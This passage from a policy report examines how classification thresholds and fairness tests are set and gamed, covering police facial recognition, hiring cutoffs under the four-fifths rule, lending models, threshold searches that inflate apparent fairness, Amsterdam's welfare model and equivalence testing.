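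The missing words about settings matter because someone still has to choose a setting. The Home Office says its recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, and the police can consider changes to them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs also treated the 2024 reversal as an operational matter.

### The plans for a new law

The government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would create an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, alongside the duty to test for bias. The Home Office says the watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force that ignores the rules from using the technology. Ministers will write a legal code of practice, in consultation with the watchdog, to set standards for all forces.

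These plans grew out of the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which proposed that forces follow specific rules and testing protocols to guard against bias. In the Home Office's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government promises a body with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards". The response also calls for systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

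The announcement doesn't specify a threshold, a maximum disparity or a form of test. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans but asks how national technical and operational standards will emerge and who will decide whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable. He expects more detail when the Police Reform Bill reaches Parliament.

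The law is unlikely to fix a threshold as a number, and it probably shouldn't, because a score of 0.80 on Cognitec's scale is not equivalent to 0.80 on Idemia's. The code could instead specify who may change a threshold, what evidence they need, and whether they must tell anyone. A duty to test would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the laboratory had already tested the system and the police chiefs knew the result.

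## Cutoff scores set to satisfy disparity rules in hiring and lending

American employers were choosing thresholds under a disparity rule decades before British police were. In hiring, the threshold is called a cutoff score, and since 1978 federal agencies have given employers a target ratio for setting it. Courts have had to decide how much an employer proves by reaching that ratio.

### The four-fifths rule

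Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact, so an employer can break the law by using a test that screens out one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to. Plaintiffs must first show the disparity, usually with statistics. The employer can then defend the test by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity.

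In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies required validation, or evidence that a test was related to the job, only if the test had an adverse impact. The agencies therefore needed a quick way to recognise adverse impact. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) gives the example of a test that 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants pass. The ratio is 60%, so the test breaks the rule.

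The agencies called the rule a rule of thumb, and it has never been a legal definition of discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a smaller disparity can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the sample is small. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that courts, too, had used the rule only as a rule of thumb. But validation is technical and expensive, so employers have a strong incentive to stay above 80% to avoid it.

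The ratio doesn't account for sample size, while a significance test depends heavily on it, so the two can lead to different conclusions. Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm with ten male and ten female applicants that hires three of the men and two of the women. The ratio is 0.67, which breaks the four-fifths rule, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would still have broken the rule, but with men hired at the lower rate.

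With large samples, a disparity can satisfy the rule and still be highly statistically significant. Suppose 5,000 people from each of two groups take a test, and 50% of one group and 46% of the other pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.92, but the p-value is below 0.0001. Courts consider both the size of a disparity and its statistical significance, without a fixed formula for combining them.

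### The Memphis cutoff

In 2000, 63 Black and 57 white police sergeants in Memphis competed for promotion to lieutenant. They first took a written test of job knowledge. The city had agreed with the police that only candidates who scored at least 70 would go on to the later stages. At that cutoff, the pass rate for Black candidates was less than 45% of the rate for white candidates.

Mark Jones, the psychologist who designed the test, lowered the cutoff to 66. He also gave everyone credit for nine questions he considered faulty. The court in *Johnson v. City of Memphis*, a related case, described 66 as the score needed to satisfy the four-fifths rule. After these changes, 51 white candidates (89.5%) and 47 Black candidates (74.6%) passed, a ratio of 0.83. If two fewer Black candidates had passed, the ratio would have been just below 0.80.

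In the Sixth Circuit case *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), four Black sergeants who had scored between 57 and 65 sued, and the city argued that meeting the four-fifths rule settled the question of adverse impact. The majority disagreed, because other statistics may provide evidence of adverse impact even when the four-fifths rule does not. The sergeants' expert had found the difference in pass rates statistically significant. He also described the 6.4-point gap between the groups' average scores as large, and moving the cutoff could not change that gap.

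The city therefore had to justify the cutoff, and it couldn't. Jones testified that he had not validated it, saw no value in it and had used a cutoff only because the union forced him to. The trial judge found that it was arbitrary and did not measure minimum qualifications. One white candidate who passed only after the changes went on to rank second overall, which suggests that the original cutoff would have excluded one of the best people. The appeals court upheld promotions and back pay for all four sergeants. It did not fault the city for lowering the cutoff from 70 to 66, but nobody could connect either score to the job.

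Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She wrote that employers had relied on the four-fifths rule for 20 years and would now face lawsuits based on "the newest statistical flavor of the month", with no guidance on which test to use. She has a point, because whether the difference in Memphis pass rates is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test. By the author's calculation, the ordinary two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and Fisher's exact test about 0.06. If one more Black candidate had passed, both p-values would have been above 0.05.

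### The exam Nassau County scored afterwards

Nassau County, on Long Island, reduced a disparity by changing which parts of an exam counted. The Justice Department had sued the county's police department for discrimination in 1977. Linda Gottfredson (1996), in *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests*, writes that the two sides agreed in 1990 to develop a new entrance exam that either had no adverse impact or was demonstrably related to the job. About 25,000 people took it in 1994. According to *Reverse discrimination* (2010), experts then checked its 25 sections for adverse impact and job relevance, and the county counted only nine.

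A group of 68 white, Latino and female applicants sued, arguing that an exam designed to reduce the disadvantage to minority candidates necessarily discriminated against them. The Second Circuit ruled for the county in 1999, in an opinion by Judge Keith. According to Zhang (2010), in *Hayden v. County of Nassau*, the county had considered race in designing the exam but had administered and scored it in a race-neutral way. The same nine sections counted for everyone. The plaintiffs also complained that they would have scored higher if the other sections had counted. The court answered that they had still scored higher, on average, than the Black applicants the change was meant to help, according to an encyclopedia article, *Hayden v. County of Nassau*.

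The courts dismissed the case without a trial, so they never decided whether the exam picked good police officers. Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, thought it did not. The developers' analysis of police work had identified reasoning, judgement and inferential thinking as the most critical skills. Yet the scored version kept only personality scales and a reading test, which applicants could pass by reading as well as the bottom 1% of serving officers in a research sample. She wrote that the exam might be "at best only marginally better than tossing a coin". In her view, the law is based on the false assumption that all groups would do equally well on an unbiased test, and so it pushes employers to drop the parts that best predict performance.

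The Justice Department rejected this. In the hearing record *Civil Rights Division of the U.S. Department of Justice* (House Judiciary Committee, 1997), Isabelle Katz Pinzler, the department's acting civil rights chief, says that the exam tested reading comprehension as well as traits such as teamwork. She says this approach predicts job performance better than a test of cognitive abilities alone.

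Her comparison does not really answer the criticism. Gottfredson agrees that adding personality measures to a good cognitive test often improves prediction, but objects to removing the cognitive part. The useful comparison would be between the nine sections that counted and the best exam the county could have made from all 25.

### One cutoff for everyone

Some employers used to rank applicants only against others of the same race, a practice called race-norming. Gottfredson notes that it reduces disparity with less loss of productivity than lowering the standard for everybody. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In US hiring, this rules out the separate thresholds that researchers have proposed for equalising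 error rates between these groups.

The ban does not expressly stop an employer from calculating how each group would do at several cutoffs and then applying one of them to everyone. New Jersey did this for a firefighter exam in 1999, using the four-fifths rule to compare the cutoffs. Twenty-five of the 27 unsuccessful candidates who appealed described themselves as white. The Third Circuit ruled against the candidates in *Antonelli v. State of New Jersey* (2005).

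That decision offers only limited support for choosing a cutoff this way, because the candidates mainly objected to which questions counted. The judges found that a court order had settled which questions would count three months before the exam. They also found no harm to white candidates, who averaged 49.9 on the disputed part, compared with 50.2 for Black candidates and 49.2 for Hispanic candidates. But they suggested that a state might be discriminating intentionally if it acted out of a desire to benefit one racial group, and cited *Hayden* as a decision that pointed the other way.

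The timing became more important after the Supreme Court decided *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any minority candidates had scored high enough for promotion. The Court held that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to liability for disparate impact. The Court reasoned that if an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it cannot take the bigger step of discarding the test for the same reason. Before giving a test, however, an employer may still consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

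An employer therefore faces fairly little legal risk if it sets the same cutoff for everyone in advance, even if it considers the group results of earlier exams. Lowering the cutoff after seeing the results, as Memphis did, is riskier. Nobody in *Isabel* challenged the lower cutoff as discrimination against white candidates, but somebody probably would today. *Hayden*, where the county decided after the exam which parts to count, might also be decided differently now.

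### The rule as a target for software

Many companies that sell models for scoring job applicants use the four-fifths rule to measure fairness. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who compare a new model's selection rates across groups and, if the rates differ significantly, remove the data that contribute to the difference and rebuild the model until it passes. Some researchers automate this by searching for the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates between groups is at least four-fifths.

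Raghavan and Kim consider this a misuse of the rule. A court examines how a test affected actual applicants, while a developer has to guess who will apply. A model that passes on data from New York may fail in Atlanta. The developer also chooses the data, and can improve the ratio by adding well-qualified people from the group with the lower selection rate. If the audit uses a significance test, a smaller dataset will make the audit easier to pass, as it did for facial recognition.

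Selection rates also don't measure accuracy. A useless model that scored everyone at random would select all groups at about the same rate. An employer could also pick a cutoff that two groups pass equally often, even though one group scores higher among those who pass. If recruiters then use the scores to rank the people who passed, the disparity returns at the next stage.

But Raghavan and Kim see a place for these tests, because comparing selection rates does not depend on past performance reviews, which may be biased. They would keep the comparison and also require audits to report how accurate a model is for each group at the thresholds the employer intends to use, and whether a given score predicts the same outcome in each group. In their view, passing an audit should not protect a company from lawsuits.

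Pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played a set of short games, was an early example of building the four-fifths rule into a product. It checked its models against the rule before releasing them. A 2021 audit by Christo Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the software did what the company claimed. The company paid for the audit, and four of the eight authors worked there. The audit mainly examined whether the company carried out its fairness checks properly, not whether the games identified good employees. If a company releases only models with a ratio above 0.8, finding such a ratio in the same data mostly confirms that it followed its own procedure.

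### New York City's audits at the median

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one. The law doesn't set a minimum for this ratio.

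Few employers will use the median as their cutoff. In the exam example, where two groups of equal size are half a standard deviation apart, 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above the median, so the auditor would report a ratio of 0.67. If the employer's cutoff were one standard deviation above group A's average, the actual ratio would be 0.42. The auditor can also miss a disparity, since groups whose scores have different spreads may pass equally often at the median but not at a higher cutoff.

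The median has some advantages as a test threshold. It works for employers that use the same tool with different cutoffs, and for those that only rank applicants and have no cutoff. Nobody can shift the median to get a more favorable ratio. It also leaves many people on both sides, so the auditor isn't comparing only a handful of successes. But the employer's actual cutoff is the one that affects applicants, and the city could have required results for both.

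### Less discriminatory models in lending

Lenders also use thresholds when they approve applicants whose scores suggest they will repay. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should make lenders, employers and landlords search for a fairer model before they use one with a disparate impact. For almost any prediction problem, a developer can build many models that are equally accurate overall but differ in how they treat groups. So a model with a smaller disparity and the same accuracy almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look for it. Rejected applicants can't search for it themselves because they lack the data and computing power.

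Under the proposed duty, a lender whose model has a ratio of 0.85 would still have to look for one that reaches 0.90 without predicting any worse. The lender should compare the models at the same approval rate, because a more lenient threshold tends to raise the ratio by itself. A developer who rebuilds a model until it passes the four-fifths rule also tries many models and compares their disparities, but can stop at 0.80 and may sacrifice accuracy to get there.

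It is difficult to decide when two models are equally good. In 2020, the online lender Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor the fairness of its model. The firm found an alternative with a smaller disparity for Black applicants, but by its final report in 2024, the firm and Upstart had not agreed on whether the alternative performed as well. The firm was willing to treat the models as equivalent if the difference in accuracy was within statistical uncertainty, but Upstart was not.

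Upstart had a commercial reason to object, but its objection has some merit, because even a much worse model would count as equivalent if the dataset were small enough.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees many nonbank lenders, also backed away from disparate-impact liability (Appel 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It argued that disparate-impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

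On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the main reason is that employers who can be liable for disparate effects alone will feel pressure to make decisions by race. Under the opinion, plaintiffs would also have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office called the Guidelines' validation process "incomprehensible".

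Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The four-fifths rule formally remains in place until a final rule takes effect, although the EEOC no longer pursues the cases it was designed for.

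Disparate impact is still law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still be liable, though they should expect to see its arguments in court. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine as one of the few ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. She thinks the law is still right to judge any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires.

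Workers can still sue, but it will be harder without the EEOC because rejected applicants rarely know how other applicants fared. The agency has also proposed to stop collecting data on the race and sex of employers' workforces. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* quotes one commentator who finds the proposal ironic because employers can use the same data to defend themselves.

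Some states are filling the gap. Colorado will require employers to report workforce data to the state from July 2027, even if the federal requirement ends, according to Littler. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence.

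An employer may now face a private or state claim over a disparity if it ignores group results, or a claim of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC still pursues, if it changes a cutoff because of them. The safest cutoff is probably one the employer has validated as a measure of minimum competence and set before anyone takes the test.

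## Setting a threshold, and the errors that come from searching for one

An employer that sets its cutoff in advance still has to decide what it should be. Doctors have had a method for this for about 50 years. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a doctor who knows which costs matter can use decision theory to set the cutoff for a diagnostic test. The insurer can use the same method for its fraud scores.

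### A threshold derived from costs

The insurer should first write down what the decision is and who is harmed by each kind of error. If it investigates an honest claimant, that person waits for the money and may have to hand over bank statements. If it misses a fraudster, it loses the payout, and other customers eventually pay through their premiums. A false positive mostly harms someone outside the company, so the insurer will probably underestimate that harm unless claimants have a say.

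It then has to put a cost on each error, measured against the right decision for that person. Only the ratio matters. Suppose the insurer decides that missing a fraudster is four times as bad as investigating an honest claimant, so the costs are 4 and 1. If a claim has probability p of being fraudulent, investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × 4. Investigating is cheaper when p is above 0.2. In general, the insurer should investigate if

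p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

At exactly 0.2, the insurer investigates four honest people for each fraudster it catches, which is the trade it said it would accept.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the claims given a probability of 0.2 are fraudulent. The insurer's scores from 0 to 100 are not probabilities, but its data show the fraud rate in each score range: 2% below 60, 36% from 60 to 79, and 81% at 80 or more. A cutoff of 0.2 therefore means a threshold of 60 rather than 80. The total cost is also lower at 60, where the insurer investigates 117 honest people and misses 35 fraudsters, for a cost of 117 + 4 × 35 = 257. At 80, the cost is 27 + 4 × 85 = 367.

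The insurer should also check calibration within each group. Among claims scoring between 60 and 79, 41% of group A's are fraudulent but only 32% of group B's. Both figures are well above 0.2, so the difference doesn't matter here. If the costs had implied a cutoff of 0.35, the same score would have justified an investigation in group A but not in group B.

The next consideration is how many claims the investigators can handle. A threshold of 60 sends them 282. If they can handle only 200, the threshold has to rise until about 200 claims qualify, and it will move again whenever the workload or staffing changes. If they could handle 500, the threshold should still stay at 60, because the extra investigations would cost more than they saved.

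The threshold of 60 is also the one that failed the fairness test. The insurer could look for a less discriminatory model, or ask whether it has put too low a cost on investigating honest people. A threshold of 80 would be better than 60 if a false positive were at least 0.56 times as bad as a miss, which is a reasonable view. But the insurer should then state the new costs and accept that it will miss another 50 fraudsters, because a p-value of 0.08 doesn't measure the costs of errors or the number of fraudsters missed.

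### Writing the plan before the test

Once the threshold is fixed, the insurer can write the test plan. Pre-specification means recording the threshold, the groups, the measure of disparity and the statistical test before anyone sees the test data. The plan should also say what will happen if the system fails the test, because otherwise the obvious response is to try another threshold.

The plan must also set the sample size. If the true false positive rates are 5% and 8%, the insurer needs about 1,060 honest claimants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the author's calculation. If the rates are 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300. The insurer has 900, which is too few in either case.

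The insurer should then run the test on claims that were not used to train the model or choose the threshold. It should still publish the results for every other threshold alongside the main result, so that readers can see whether the chosen threshold is unusual.

### The arithmetic of searching for a pass

Many deployers reverse this order. They run the fairness test at several settings and keep one that passes. Suppose there is a real disparity, and the test would detect it 80% of the time at each of ten settings. If the ten tests were independent, the chance that all of them detected it would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the chance that at least one setting passed would be 89%.

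| Power at each setting | 1 setting | 3 settings | 5 settings | 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

A scientist who tests ten non-existent effects at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The deployer's search is much more likely to succeed, because each test has a 20% chance of success rather than 5%.

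In practice the tests are not independent. Everyone who scores at least 80 also scores at least 60, so two thresholds tried on one sample share many false positives, and their results tend to agree. By the author's calculation, if the ten test statistics had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass would fall from 89% to about 62%. At a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 36%, still nearly twice the 20% for a single threshold.

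The insurer is likely to pass after trying only two thresholds. The test's power is about 73% at 60 and 41% at 80, so if the results were independent, the insurer would have a 70% chance of passing at one or the other. Because the tests overlap, the chance is about 64%. However much they overlap, it can't be lower than 59%, the chance of passing at 80 alone.

Testing again at 80 on fresh claims would remove the luck that comes from picking a winner. But a new sample of the same size would still pass 59% of the time, because fresh data do nothing about low power. (An equivalence test does, since too little data makes a system fail it.)

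The standard correction for multiple tests makes a fairness test even easier to pass when the deployer hopes to find no difference. Dividing the 5% significance level by ten, to allow for ten tests, lowers the power of each test from 80% to about 50%. *Fairness Hacking* suggests borrowing such corrections from work on p-hacking, where they are sensible because the analyst hopes to find a difference. The useful remedy here is a record of every test the deployer ran.

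### Fairness gains that shrink on new data

Emily Black co-wrote the proposal that lenders should have to search for less discriminatory models, and she has also studied how such a search can mislead. In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall gave the name "discrimination-hacking" to choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, which can be deliberate or accidental.

They trained four common types of model to reduce the gap between the rates at which men and women received a favourable prediction, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 percentage points, against 9 to 11 for the others. But in its best split, its gap was only 6.7 points, smaller than that of any other model in the same split. A lender could have made logistic regression look like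 the fairest of the four models by reporting only that split.

The second dataset, on German borrowers, showed a similar reversal. Logistic regression had a gap of 0.8 points in its best division, compared with 3.6 to 6.3 for the others. This evidence is weaker because logistic regression's average gap of 9.2 points was barely worse than theirs. The dataset also covers only 1,000 people, so chance alone will move the results by several points.

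In another experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models in one place and then applied them in another. The table gives the gap between men and women in percentage points.

| Model | Suffolk County, Boston | More rural part of Greater Boston | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
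| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

All eight gaps grew, and the fairest model in California was third fairest in Tennessee. Randomly splitting one dataset would not have revealed this, because both parts would have come from the same place. So a held-out sample protects against overfitting to chance patterns, but not against a change in the population.

These are small demonstrations on public datasets, and they concern choosing a model rather than a threshold. But the same logic applies to thresholds, so a deployer who tries many of them on one sample is also choosing partly by luck.

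American courts have long made plaintiffs show that a disparity is not a product of chance or of a convenient comparison, and Black and colleagues reasonably argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard. They suggest that deployers report confidence intervals for fairness measures, record every analysis they ran and register their testing plans in advance. They concede that registration has limits outside experiments, one being that a company may already have looked at the data. A regulator could avoid this problem by testing models on a secret population, but it would have to change that population regularly, because developers have overfitted even to hidden test sets.

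### One model, 28 evaluations

A deployer can also change the evaluation without changing the model or the threshold. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much difference this makes. They used US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance, and built 61,440 versions of the model by combining nine design choices. Their fairness measure is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. It runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1.

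They then evaluated every version in 28 ways, without changing any predictions. The evaluations differed in whether they compared each racial group separately or combined all minorities into one group, whether they left out some small groups, and whether they used the whole dataset or a subset such as the residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart.

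One fairly typical model scored 0.64 when the researchers used the full test data and compared every group separately. Merging the minorities into a single group cut the score to 0.02 without changing any predictions, because averaging hid the groups that the model treated badly.

The 94.5% figure needs careful interpretation because comparing all groups separately means reporting the largest gap between any two, and some groups are very small. The two smallest together make up 0.33% of the data. In a subset such as San Francisco, a group may have so few members that its true positive rate is 0 or 1 by chance, which pushes the largest gap towards 1. Some of the spread is therefore noise rather than hidden discrimination, though someone looking for a flattering number can use either.

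Simson and colleagues compared the usual cutoff of 0.5 with treating the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% of people as uninsured. The choice of cutoff alone explained 8% of the variation in fairness scores between the models, and its interaction with the method of dividing the data into training and test sets explained another 31%. The 10% cutoff gave the best average scores under three of these methods and almost the worst possible under the fourth, which an analyst who examined the cutoff on its own would have missed.

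Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, involves running every reasonable combination of choices and publishing the whole distribution of results. Re-evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes little computing, and a random 1% of the 61,440 versions was enough to identify the most important design choices. But the grid of results also makes it easy to find the one evaluation that makes a model look fair. The researchers warn against this, and the method only works as a safeguard if the deployer publishes all the results.

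Choosing between different measures of fairness is harder to police. *Fairness Hacking* cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right, and an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards when two groups reoffend at different rates. The paper does not accuse either side of hacking, but a company in Northpointe's position will always have a measure it can cite in its defence. Correcting for multiple testing does not help with this, so the deployer has to justify its measure before it knows the result.

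### Searched cutoffs in medical tests

Medical researchers have known about this problem for much longer. Researchers evaluating a diagnostic test often try every possible cutoff on a group of patients, pick the best one, and report the test's accuracy at that cutoff in the same patients. Mariska Leeflang and colleagues analysed the resulting bias in 2008, and several other teams have simulated it.

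Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the error that comes from searching for a cutoff, using data from real patients. The questionnaire has nine questions, and a higher score suggests depression. They pooled 100 studies covering 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated them as a complete population. They defined the best cutoff as the one with the highest sum of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the share of people without depression whom the test correctly clears). In that population, the best cutoff was 8, and its sensitivity was 80.4%.

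The team then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and looked for the best cutoff in each. These cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the right one. Choosing the cutoff this way overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With samples of 1,000 people, the cutoffs still ranged from 5 to 11, and the average overstatement was 1.8 points. When the researchers fixed the cutoff at 8 beforehand, the average error was less than one point at every sample size, including 100.

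Searching for a threshold barely affected specificity, because about 90% of the people in each sample did not have depression. As with false alerts, the error comes from the smaller group. An earlier review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires found a median of 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. In samples of roughly that size, searching overstated sensitivity by about five percentage points.

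All these samples came from the same population, so the differences between their best cutoffs were due to chance. Levis and colleagues note that researchers who find an unusual best cutoff often conclude that their type of patient needs its own. A separate cutoff for a small demographic group may likewise fit little more than noise.

Under STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors should state each cutoff, explain it, and say whether they specified it beforehand or found it by exploring the data. The 2015 version has 30 items, and over 200 journals endorse it, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*. STARD-AI, a version for AI released in 2025, adds items on where the data came from, how people labelled them, external evaluation and fairness, as *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines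 in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes.

The checklist allows authors to search for a threshold but requires them to disclose the search, so readers can discount the result. Authors don't always comply, and *TRIAGE* criticizes papers on diagnostic AI for frequently omitting how they selected the threshold. Fairness claims would benefit from the same disclosure rule.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

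A careful deployer can run into the same trouble, as Amsterdam did. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications its staff should investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out characteristics such as gender, nationality and age. The city also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its data, which few governments would do.

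Officials said they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so they measured fairness by comparing the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the results depended on this choice. Its figures for the original model follow, with ratios calculated for this report.

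| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio (non-Dutch to Dutch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

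By the last measure, the model was unfair to Dutch applicants.

The city tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training cases. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the opposite among the other cases. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. The correction dealt only with nationality, and it widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else.

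In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged men more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better than they were at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city stopped the pilot that November.

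The evidence doesn't settle whether the correction overshot. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and chance may also have contributed. By the author's calculation, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants or more. The pilot does show that near-equality in the earlier applications did not carry over to new ones.

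The threshold was probably wrong as well. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If about 7% of people really deserve investigation, and half of the training cases did, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%, by the author's calculation. Under the cost formula, that threshold makes sense only if missing a bad application is about ten times as harmful as wrongly investigating someone, which is an odd position for a city that wanted fewer wrongful investigations. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low. It says that raising it would easily have reduced the number of people flagged, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain.

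Amsterdam was right to give reasons for its fairness measure, measure the caseworkers' bias for comparison, and give up on the model when the live results were bad. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If so, it makes sense to repeat the harmless trial on new applications after every correction, before the model affects anyone.

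The city went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often, according to its own analysis. The government's public Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. But the register's entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics.

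## Tests that can support a claim of equal treatment

A deployer who wants to claim that a classifier treats groups equally can use an equivalence test, which requires showing that any difference is smaller than a set margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended this kind of test for generic drugs since 1992, according to an older *Guidance for Industry*, and updated its advice in May 2026 in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original, and a small trial that finds no significant difference is not enough.

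### How an equivalence test works

The tester first chooses the margin, which is the range of disparities too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that for generic drugs, the ratio between the two products must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The range is the same whichever way the ratio is taken, because 1 divided by 1.25 is 0.80. Suppose the insurer adopts this range for the ratio of its false positive rates.

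The insurer then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the assumption that group B's rate is at least 1.25 times group A's, and the other that it is at most 0.80 times group A's. The insurer can claim equality only if it rejects both assumptions at the 5% level. Running two tests doesn't raise the chance of wrongly claiming equality above 5%, because the true ratio can't be too high and too low at once.

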